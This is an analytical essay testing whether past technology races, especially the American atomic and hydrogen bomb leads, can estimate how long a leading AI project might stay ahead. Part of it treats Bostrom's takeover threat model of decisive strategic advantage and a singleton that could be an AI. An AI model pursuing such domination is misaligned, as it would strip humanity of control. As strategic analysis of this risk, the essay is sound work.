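# Past technology races as a guide to how long an AI leader stays ahead

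## The historical races listed in Superintelligence and what was concluded from them

A technology race is a contest between rival projects, usually run by states or companies, to build the same thing first. In the twentieth century, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop atomic and hydrogen bombs, satellites, crewed spaceflight, and the missiles that carry nuclear warheads. Each time, the winner had the technology to itself for a while before the other side caught up. Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used the length of these leads to estimate how far ahead of its competitors a leading AI project might one day be.

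The lag in a technology race, or the winner's lead, is the calendar time between when the first project reaches a milestone and when another project does. The milestone is whatever event counts as having the technology, such as a first test explosion or a weapon entering service. The nearest rival is the second project to reach it, whoever runs it and wherever it is. A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate a new one. Much of the difficulty in using these races is deciding which ones belong in the reference class and which event to treat as the milestone.

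The best-known use of this reference class is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. The book is about what could happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. Its fifth chapter contains a box on the history of technology races (Box 5) and a table of six races from the twentieth century.

### One leader or many

Bostrom opens the chapter by asking whether one AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future, or whether many projects would advance together with none securing a permanent lead. He calls the first outcome a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project with that advantage could suppress its competitors and form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at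 the top. That agency could be, for example, a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

How long an AI leader would stay ahead depends heavily on how fast AI would improve after matching people. Bostrom calls this period of improvement the takeoff. It begins when a machine reaches rough parity with a representative adult who has the information and tools of a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", far above the combined intellectual capability of present-day humanity. The crossover is the point in between after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do.

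He sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow one lasts decades or centuries and a moderate (or medium) one months or years. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days in chapter 4, and chapter 5 stretches it to weeks. The speed at any moment follows a schematic formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom concedes that the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these terms. He expected progress to accelerate past the crossover because the system itself then supplies most of the design effort, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. For that reason, and because he thought recalcitrance might well be low near the human level, he judged a fast or medium takeoff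 more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one.

Diffusion also affects the gap, because followers catch up more easily when they can copy the leader's ideas. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows whoever is in front, but adds that the headwind need not grow with the lead. A project that falls too far behind may no longer be able to absorb what the leader is doing, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead.

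None of this establishes how many months or years separate two projects at the start of a takeoff. Without an estimate of that gap, we can't tell whether a takeoff of a given length would leave room for a second project, so Bostrom looked to history for one.

### From one race to six

Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong had already done so in 2011, in an extended abstract for the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. They supposed that a state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project", named after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI. The state would then use that AI to speed up its research. To judge whether a government could get that far ahead, they listed the years in which the first five nuclear powers tested a bomb: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964.

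They called these delays substantial and noted that two of the followers had help. The Soviet test of 1949 drew on extensive espionage inside the Manhattan Project, and the British test of 1952 drew on Britain's formal participation in the project. The gaps would presumably have been longer without that help.

Shulman and Armstrong argued that if AI made research much faster, a rival only a few months behind could be many generations behind in the technology it could field. They thought a lead of many generations was far more likely than a lead of one to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The leader could then keep its monopoly with much less spending and loss of life than the United States would have needed to keep its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

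The list provides little evidence about lags. Only the first of its four intervals, from 1945 to 1949, separates a leader from its nearest rival; the other three are gaps between later arrivals. That leaves a single observation, the atomic bomb, which had one of the longest lags on record among comparable projects.

Bostrom argues in Box 5 that gaps between leaders and followers have narrowed over history as knowledge has spread faster. China kept a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years. Production may have begun around 3000 BC, and revealing the technique was punishable by death. By one account, a Japanese expedition seized silkworm eggs and four young women who knew the craft around AD 300, though Bostrom warns in a note that the story may be too good to be true. Byzantium acquired the technique in 522. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, but Europeans didn't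 master it until the eighteenth century. Wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC but reached the Americas only after Columbus. The Agricultural Revolution took thousands of years to spread, the Industrial Revolution hundreds, and the information revolution decades. Bostrom jokingly adds the video game Dance Dance Revolution, which spread from Japan to Europe and North America within a year.

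For the twentieth century, he chose six technologies that the superpowers regarded as strategically important for military or symbolic reasons. His table gives the year each of ten countries acquired them. The last row of the table below adds the lags, which he states in the text and calls very approximate.

| | Fission bomb | Fusion bomb | Satellite launch | Human launch | ICBM | MIRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
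| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 1958 | 1961 | 1959 | 1970 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 1957 | 1961 | 1960 | 1975 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1957 | 1971 | – | 1968 | 1979 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 1965 | – | 1985 | 1985 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 1970 | 2003 | 1971 | 2007 |
| India | 1974 | 1998 | 1980 | – | 2012 | 2014 |
| Israel | 1979? | ? | 1988 | – | 2008 | 2008? |
| Pakistan | 1998 | – | – | – | – | – |
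| North Korea | 2006 | – | 1998? | – | 2006 | – |
| South Africa | 1979? | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Lag of nearest rival, in months** | **49** | **36** | **4** | **1** | **4** | **60** |

A fission bomb is the original atomic bomb, and a fusion bomb is the hydrogen bomb. In this table, an ICBM (intercontinental ballistic missile) is a missile in service with a range above 5,000 kilometres. MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) technology lets one missile carry several warheads and send them to different targets. Some of the later entries are imprecise. Britain's 1968 missile was the Polaris, bought from the United States, and India's 2014 entry refers to a system not yet in service when the book came out.

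### What the six lags look like

Bostrom concluded from these figures that when a technology matters strategically, the follower usually arrives "a few months to a few years" after the leader. The range is right, but the lags of 1, 4, 4, 36, 49 and 60 months are not spread evenly over it. Three rivals caught up within four months, and the other three took at least three years. No race had a lag close to the median of 20 months or the mean of just under 26.

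In the table, the two bombs and the multiple-warhead missile suggest that a leader will stay ahead for years, but the satellite, the crewed flight and the intercontinental missile suggest a few months at most. An estimate of "about two years" falls between these two groups and doesn't match any of the races.

Small choices also change the summary figures a good deal. The table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, one year after the American one, but the lag in the text is 36 months. Bostrom explains in a note that the Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, but that he treats the 1955 test, in which fusion supplied most of the power, as the first "true" fusion bomb. Measuring to the 1953 test instead gives a lag of nine months, which lowers the median of the six lags from 20 months to six and a half.

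Leaving out the two space races has the opposite effect. In *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) asked how useful bombs and space projects are for picturing what will happen with AI. One participant, Diego Caleiro, answered that the space projects were flamboyant displays, like a peacock's tail, and that bombs and other military technology should carry more weight in the comparison because AI is actually powerful. Without the space races, four rows remain, with lags of 49, 36, 4 and 60 months, and the median more than doubles to 42.5 months. Caleiro's argument has some merit, because a project that wants power has different reasons for speed and secrecy than one that wants prestige. But the two groups are hard to separate, since the rockets that put satellites and people into orbit were closely related to the missiles, and the intercontinental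 missile, clearly a military technology, had one of the shortest lags in the table.

Another weakness is that the table's six rows are not independent trials. The same two states finished first and second in every one, within a span of about thirty years, and four of the six technologies depend on large rockets. A programme that was good at rockets would tend to be close behind in several rows at once. The table is closer to a record of two long contests, one in nuclear explosives and one in rocketry, each with several milestones.

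### Bostrom's own cautions

Bostrom estimated the figures from a variety of sources, and in a note he calls the time gap "often somewhat arbitrary" because it depends on how one defines equivalent capabilities. He gives the example of radar, which at least two countries were using within a couple of years of its introduction. He could not find exact figures in months, so he left it out of the table. If he had included it, it might have been the one case to fall in the empty middle.

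He also doubted that bombs and rockets were the closest parallel. All six technologies needed new physical infrastructure, and AI might need much less, which could make mathematical inventions a better match. These are usually published openly, so everyone can use them at once, but he mentioned that a government agency discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for several years. Large software projects might be closer still, but he found it hard to give clear examples. Developers release software in stages and competing products often do different things, so there is no single day when a rival catches up. Grace listed this gap among her suggestions for further research, asking how much development times differ between modern software projects and what determines the differences.

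In many of the races, the laggard benefited from espionage and public information. Merely demonstrating that something works can encourage others to develop it independently, and fear of falling behind makes them try harder. Bostrom thought that globalisation and increased surveillance might shorten typical lags further. If so, figures from the Cold War overstate how long a leader can now expect to stay ahead.

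Bostrom did not think the lag would shrink to nothing, though, unless the competitors deliberately coordinated. Some projects will happen to have better staff, leadership, facilities or ideas. If two projects take different approaches and one works better, the other project may need many months to switch, even if it can closely monitor the leader. A member of the reading group objected that a rival with access to the leader's code could just run it. Another replied, some years later, that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. Bostrom wrote only about close monitoring, which is a weaker condition than having the code.

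### From lags to takeoffs

The six lags are meant to be compared with the possible durations of a takeoff. If two projects go through takeoff at the same pace, their takeoffs overlap whenever the lag between them is shorter than the time each one takes.

All six historical lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom therefore concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, because the first would finish before the second began. In a slow takeoff, several projects would very probably overlap. Either outcome could easily happen in a medium takeoff.

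Going by the lags in the table, none of the six rivals would have started in time if the takeoff had lasted two weeks. Three would have if it had lasted anywhere from five months to three years, and all six would have only if it had lasted more than five years. The lags fall into two groups with nothing in between, so the historical odds stay at one half across most of the range that counts as medium. It would therefore help more to know which group of races AI resembles than whether a takeoff would last eight months or thirty, since the odds are the same for both durations.

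The conclusions about very fast and very slow takeoffs don't depend on the exact figures. If every lag in the table were doubled or halved, a takeoff of a few days would still leave no room for a second project, and one of several decades would still leave plenty. The precise dates matter only for takeoffs between these extremes, where the history is also least helpful.

Overlap does not determine whether the leader ends up dominant. For Bostrom, the key question is how many projects finish the takeoff so close in capability that none can dominate the rest. He returns to his cyclists, now climbing a steep hill. The one in front reaches the top first and speeds down the other side while the other is still climbing, so the distance between them grows. In the same way, a lag that stays constant in months can turn into a growing difference in capability if progress is accelerating. Bostrom illustrates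 this with a project that starts only six months ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes a similar amplification from a seven-day lead, without appealing to past races.

### How others read the table

Grace keeps to the book's wording in her summary of the passage and writes that, for some historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of those following it. In her own notes, she adds that a large gap can open because a project makes an abrupt jump or because it grows faster than the others for a sustained period. Historical lags like those in Box 5 show how long the rival took, but not which of these put the leader ahead. The difference matters because a lead from a jump that depends on one idea disappears as soon as the rival has the idea, while an advantage in growth lasts as long as whatever causes it.

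The same post includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that new technologies do not usually give a small group a decisive strategic advantage, because they spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or a coalition. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everybody else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size, and it usually earns more by selling or leasing the technology than by hoarding it. Anyone who predicts a decisive advantage must therefore argue that AI is unusual. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Caleiro thought this requirement too strict, since a project could get its way by outmatching a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies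 of the northern hemisphere, without producing more than everyone else combined.

None of the six leads in the table, including the four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, ended in world domination, which gives Christiano's view some support. This record does not refute Bostrom, who used the races only to estimate how long a leader stays ahead. He relied on the argument about takeoff speed to judge how much a leader could do with that time.

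The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing critic of the idea that a single project could overtake the world in weeks, interpreted the precedents differently. In 2014 he compared the expected delays between AI projects to the years and decades that separated different nations' nuclear weapons and rockets. In the table, only countries that came third or later were decades behind the leader. North Korea tested a bomb 61 years after the United States, and China launched its first astronaut 42 years after the Soviet Union. The lags in the text of Box 5 are between the leader and its nearest rival, and the longest is five years.

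The difference matters because if decades separated AI projects, even some slow takeoffs would involve only one of them. With lags of one month to five years, only a short takeoff would exclude a second project. The phrase "years and decades" therefore makes the historical case for a lone leader seem much stronger than the one Bostrom made.

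## The atomic bomb: a four-year American monopoly

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, which gives the 49 months in Bostrom's list. The start and end of this lead are unusually clear, because both events were test explosions of a plutonium bomb and nobody disputes the dates.

Most of the Soviet lag came from a late start. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord dates major American commitment from September 1942, when the army engineer Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project and the government gave it top priority. The Trinity test followed 34 months later. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, 35 months after Groves took over, and his scientists took 48 months to test a bomb. On these dates, the late start explains 35 months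 of the 49-month lag, and slower work explains the other 14.

### Why the Soviet Union started late

David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that two Soviet physicists had calculated by 1941 that about 10 kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb. The German invasion that June stopped most of the Soviet physicists' work. In the autumn, a spy passed Moscow a secret British report that a bomb was feasible, but the German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were still asking for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory.

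By then the Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project. But they felt no urgency, even with the Americans about to test a bomb, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York account of Holloway's research (1995). That changed after Hiroshima. In January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to build the bomb "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

Ord explains why proof mattered so much by comparing a bomb programme to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A government that spends too little loses its money and gets no weapon, and until the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 nobody was sure whether the job would take years or decades.

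If the follower waits for proof that the weapon works before committing to build one, its lag can't be much shorter than the time it takes to build the weapon. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the American effort took three and a half years and that no country has built a bomb faster since. A rival that committed itself only after Hiroshima would therefore have trailed by at least three years, however good its physicists and spies were.

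### Uranium and factories

A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium, and both are hard to produce. Uranium-235 is only 0.7% of natural uranium and chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor from the common kind of uranium, and chemists can then extract it. But impurities start the chain reaction too early unless explosives crush the plutonium very fast, a technique called implosion. The Manhattan Project pursued both routes at once, and the United States dropped one bomb of each type on Japan, three days apart.

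Ord's breakdown of the budget shows that bomb design was a small part of the work. The American programme spent $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, about two thirds of it on construction, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. The uranium complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60% of the money and the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, another 20%. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4%. A rival with perfect copies of the Los Alamos drawings would still have had to build most of the production facilities.

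It would also have needed ore, and the Soviet Union couldn't buy uranium the way AI developers buy chips. Groves had set out to corner the world supply, and his purchasing trust secured 97% of known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo, according to Gordin. (Ord gives about 90% of high-grade ore.) Holloway says that in August 1945, Soviet planners didn't know where their uranium would come from. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany had found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946, prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951, the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

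Gordin concludes that Groves was right about the obstacles, and that the uranium shortage, damaged industry and the needs of civilians slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves did not anticipate that a dictator could divert a ruined economy to one goal and seize factories from Eastern Europe to help.

### What the spies and the Smyth Report gave away

Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the British and American projects. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the British programme in 1941 and worked at Los Alamos from 1944. One Soviet estimate put the total material obtained at 10,000 typewritten pages.

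Some of the most useful information was brief. In 1940, Soviet scientists concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. Spies reported in 1943 that the British and Americans were planning reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet team then tried non-uniform arrangements and almost immediately found the one that worked, a lattice of uranium lumps. The Soviets also learned from these reports that reactors make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In October 1945, Fuchs supplied a very detailed description of the implosion design.

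Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he steered them by suggesting promising lines of research and raising ideas in seminars. They then did the research themselves, which means espionage helped them more by keeping them from dead ends than by reducing their work.

The American government itself published some of what it knew about making the bomb. Groves expected knowledge to leak once his scientists went home, so he commissioned an official account, the Smyth Report, to set out what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium but left out implosion. Ord thinks it would have greatly helped most programmes, but Soviet scientists already knew much of it and used it mainly to confirm their spies' reports. They did learn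 one more secret by comparing the first two printings line by line. The first mentioned reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can stall a reactor, and the second left that sentence out, which led them to realise it mattered.

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union fall between one and two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates two years, mainly because the Soviet Union learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Holloway says only that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the economist Vladimir Shamberg (2001) objects to Russian publications that present KGB spies as the fathers of the bomb, and gives more weight to pre-war research and the state's ability to concentrate resources.

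The uranium shortage is a reason to prefer the lower end of the range. Rhodes's two-year estimate assumes that a lack of knowledge was delaying the project, but a team that had known about plutonium since 1943 still had no secure ore supply in 1945. Adding one to two years to the actual lag gives 61 to 73 months. Without spies, the fission bomb would probably have had the longest lag in Bostrom's table, exceeding the multiple-warhead missile's 60 months.

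### How long people expected the monopoly to last

Before the United States had a bomb, American officials were already guessing how long its lead would last. Gordin collects many of the forecasts, and Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces those of the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical office that became part of the CIA. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* and *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* cover the discussions of 1944 and 1945. D. F. Fleming's *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* quotes the Chicago scientists who had worked on the project.

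| Date | Forecaster | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, heads of wartime research | 3 or 4 years | Department of Energy |
| May 1945 | Groves | 20 years (1965) | Department of Energy |
| May–June 1945 | Industrialists on the project | 3 to 10 years behind in production plants | Department of Energy |
| August–September 1945 | Chicago atomic scientists | 2 to 5 years (1947–1950), for other nations generally | Fleming |
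| September 1945 | Groves | about 10 years (1955) | Gordin |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years (1950–1965), for another country | Gordin |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | perhaps 6 years (1951) | Gordin |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years (1960–1965), if in complete secrecy | Gordin |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years (1951) | Gordin |
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | 1950 to 1953 | Steury |
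| 1 June 1947 | ORE | January 1950 at the very earliest | Steury |
| 15 December 1947 | ORE | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | Steury |
| 1 July 1948 | ORE | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | Steury |
| 24 August 1949 | ORE | unchanged | Steury |

The last of these came out five days before the Soviet test. If the Soviets had first tested a bomb in mid-1953, the American lead would have been about 96 months, nearly twice the actual lead. The mid-1953 estimate was much further off as a forecast of the time remaining. In July 1948, ORE thought the monopoly would probably last another five years, but it lasted only 14 months.

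The scientists did better, though accounts differ on how much. The physicist Herbert York (1975) writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that at the end of the war most American atomic scientists expected a Soviet bomb in four or five years, which was right. Gordin rates their forecasts lower, because Bethe and Seitz were counting from 1946 and some well-informed physicists guessed much later dates. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that a Soviet bomb would take until at least 1952 and that even 1970 wouldn't surprise him. The same year, Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, expected the Soviet Union to be without a bomb "for a long time to come".

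Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years was nearly perfect if counted from Trinity, which gives 1948 or 1949, but too early if counted from their memo, which gives 1947 or 1948. Gordin finds that forecasters were vague throughout, rarely specifying whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

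Access to secrets did not make people better at predicting how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. In Gordin's collection of estimates, those who knew the most tended to give the longest, and Groves, who knew everything about the American side, gave some of the longest of all. He was an engineer who had seen how hard the factories were to build, and he knew about the secret uranium monopoly. He seems not to have considered the help that Soviet spies were providing.

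ORE's analysts made a similar mistake. In June 1947, they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Trinity test came 31 months after that reactor first ran, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950, the analysts' "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb more than four months before that date.

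Better evidence was available in January 1947, when a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for that much pure calcium was to produce uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons of it a month. ORE discounted the figure because pre-war geological surveys showed too little uranium ore in the Soviet Union to support such a programme. But Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

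Institutional interests may also have influenced the guesses. *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, credits only the Air Force with getting the date right. Gordin points out that the Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, had reason to favour an early date, while the Navy had reason to favour a late one. Historians cited in William Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) think Bush and Conant wrote their memo to talk senior officials out of the idea that a monopoly could last.

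### Britain, France and China

Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after Trinity and three years after the Soviet Union, even though British scientists had pushed the Americans into a full-scale programme and then worked at Los Alamos. In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt had also agreed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both sides ended it.

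Roosevelt showed the agreement to none of his advisers and died the following April. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from American atomic secrets. In January 1947, 17 months after Stalin's order, the British government decided to build its own bomb. This took 69 months, compared with 48 for the Soviet Union. British scientists knew a great deal about the design, but the reactors and plants were in America, so Britain had to build its own with less money and less urgency than Stalin's programme.

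France and China are weaker evidence about how long a determined rival needs, because the timing of their first tests, 15 and 19 years after Trinity, largely reflects when each country decided to begin. French physicists published some of the first work on chain reactions in 1939, but German occupation interrupted their research, and French governments did not commit to a weapon until the 1950s. France tested its first bomb in 1960. China's leaders decided to build a bomb in 1955, had Soviet technical help for part of the time, and tested one in 1964.

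### What the United States did with its lead

American leaders hoped the monopoly would help them in dealing with the Soviet Union. In May 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson called the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy, and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to use it to make the Soviet Union more manageable. By September, Stimson had changed his mind. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) concluded that the United States could not use the bomb as a lever to change the Soviet system.

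For most of the period, the United States had few bombs to back up the threat. Declassified US government figures put the stockpile at two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. These bombs were roughly as powerful as those used on Japan, and only specially modified bombers could deliver them. The Soviet Union had just won a war in which it lost 26 or 27 million people, so the United States could not rely on a dozen such bombs to defeat it.

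In a 1946 radio discussion, *The United Nations and the Bomb*, the chemist Harold Urey listed three options for the United States: do nothing, attack while nobody else had the bomb, or secure international control of atomic weapons. An attack would have meant starting another world war, against a recent ally, with few bombs and poor information about where to drop them. Gordin notes that the Americans had no agents on the ground in the Soviet Union. The United States proposed a plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Urey had thought the United States would most likely do nothing, and he was largely right.

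The monopoly did not prevent the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, the Soviet blockade of Berlin that year, or the Communist victory in China in 1949. York writes that many Americans thought it offset the Communist bloc's larger armies, and it may have made a Soviet attack on Western Europe less likely. But ORE's analysts thought such an attack unlikely anyway, and Steury thinks events proved them right.

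The mistaken forecasts may also have made using the lead seem less urgent, since a government that expected its advantage to last into the 1950s had little reason to take risks to exploit it in 1947. Colonel Raymond Franck, in his foreword to Shamberg's study, writes that the American policy of containing Soviet expansion originally assumed that a usable Soviet bomb was about a decade away.

Even an accurate estimate of the lead in years would not have shown how much advantage it gave. When officials in 1953 were again describing the Soviet Union as about four years behind, Oppenheimer (1953) replied in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* that one first had to know what it was four years behind in and how fast the situation was changing. From 1945 to 1948, the American lead amounted to a few dozen bombs at most. By the time American factories were producing bombs in quantity, the Soviet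 Union had tested its own.

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Most proposals that followed were for more uranium and plutonium, more bombs and more ways to deliver them. One group of scientists and politicians, with the physicist Edward Teller as its leading advocate, wanted to regain the lead with a different weapon, the hydrogen bomb.

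## The hydrogen bomb: a lag of nine months or three years, depending on the definition

The lag is harder to measure for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb, where both sides tested the same kind of weapon. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion nine months later, and one that worked on the same principle as the American device three years after the American test. The length of the lag depends on which Soviet test counts as the first of a hydrogen bomb.

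### Three designs

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Its yield, or explosive energy, is measured in tons of TNT, and the Nagasaki bomb yielded about 20 kilotons (20,000 tons). Much larger fission bombs are possible, but they use a lot of scarce material. The largest American one, code-named King, yielded 500 kilotons in November 1952.

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, such as those of deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen. It needs temperatures of many millions of degrees, so every hydrogen bomb contains a fission bomb to start the reaction.

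In a layered bomb, shells of uranium and fusion fuel alternate around a small fission core. The core heats the fuel, and neutrons from the fusion then split more uranium. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed this design and named it the Sloika, after a layered pastry. Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the total yield of the 1953 bomb at 400 kilotons, with about 40 from the core. Fusion released only 15 to 20% of the energy itself, but its neutrons caused most of the fission, so about 90% of the energy came directly or indirectly from fusion. The design could hold only a limited amount of fuel, and attempts to extend it to much higher yields failed.

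A two-stage bomb keeps the fission bomb and the fusion fuel apart. Radiation from the fission bomb compresses the fuel to a very high density before the blast can destroy it. Compressed fuel burns faster than it loses heat, so designers can make the second stage far larger without needing a much bigger fission bomb to ignite it. The first American device of this type, Ivy Mike, yielded 10.4 megatons, about 500 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb.

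### How the Americans found the two-stage design

When Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, his scientists had no working design. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) reconstructs what happened next from a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Edward Teller's original plan, the "classical Super", was a cylinder of liquid deuterium. A fission bomb was supposed to ignite part of it, and the burning would then spread through the rest.

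Within months, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that ignition would take enormous quantities of tritium. A reactor that makes one kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then found that even if the deuterium ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than it produced it. At the end of 1950, Teller still did not know how to build the hydrogen bomb the president had ordered.

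Early in 1951, Ulam suggested using the shock wave of a fission bomb to compress the fuel, and Teller proposed using its radiation instead. Their joint report is dated 9 March 1951. Mike exploded just under 20 months later.

### Six milestones, six lags

Mike was an experimental device that weighed more than 70 tonnes, including the equipment to refrigerate its liquid deuterium. The Soviet layered bomb, RDS-6s, was tested on a tower on 12 August 1953 but was small enough for an aircraft to carry (Atomic Archive, *The Soviet Response*). The United States replaced the liquid with solid lithium deuteride, which the Soviet bomb had already used, and tested the new design in the Castle series of 1954. The first Castle shot, Bravo, yielded 15 megatons on 1 March. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb, RDS-37, on 22 November 1955. Unlike Mike, it was dropped from a bomber, and its designers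 had halved its yield from three megatons to limit fallout and other difficulties (Wellerstein 2014, *Sakharov's turning point*).

These tests support at least six answers to who was ahead and by how much.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fusion in a test explosion | May 1951 (George) | August 1953 (RDS-6s) | United States, 27 months |
| A large fusion yield | November 1952 (Mike) | August 1953 (RDS-6s) | United States, 9 months |
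| A two-stage explosion | November 1952 (Mike) | November 1955 (RDS-37) | United States, 36 months |
| A large fusion yield from a bomb that an aircraft could carry | March 1954 (Castle Bravo) | August 1953 (RDS-6s) | Soviet Union, 6 months |
| A two-stage bomb that an aircraft could carry | March 1954 (Castle Bravo) | November 1955 (RDS-37) | United States, 20 months |
| A two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 (Redwing Cherokee) | November 1955 (RDS-37) | Soviet Union, 6 months |

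The nine-month figure requires a threshold for fusion yield that is high enough to exclude George but low enough to include RDS-6s. George was mainly a fission explosion that ignited a small amount of deuterium and tritium. If any fusion yield counts, the lag is 27 months.

Bostrom's figure of 36 months depends on his definition of a "true" fusion bomb as one that gets most of its power from fusion. Taken literally, this would exclude Mike, which got about three quarters of its energy from fission in the uranium around the fusion fuel. A better criterion is the two-stage design, which let designers build bombs of almost any size. This criterion also gives a lag of 36 months.

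American experts made a similar distinction at the time. After radioactive debris from RDS-6s reached American laboratories, a panel under Bethe reported in September 1953 that the bomb had produced "a substantial thermonuclear reaction". But the panel objected to calling it a hydrogen bomb, according to History News Network. In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, Wellerstein and Geist (2017) agree that the distinction has a technical basis, but they think American experts' habit of downgrading the bomb also has cultural and nationalistic origins. They point out that it was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. However, the Americans had already exceeded that yield with King, which used fission alone.

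If the milestone is a deliverable weapon, even which country came first is open to dispute. *Thermonuclear Weapons and the Cold War* credits the Soviet Union with the first test of a deliverable weapon that used fusion, and the United States with the first deliverable hydrogen bomb. Both statements are true if only a two-stage bomb counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States also built a few 19-tonne liquid-fuel bombs as a stopgap but never tested them, which complicates the comparison further.

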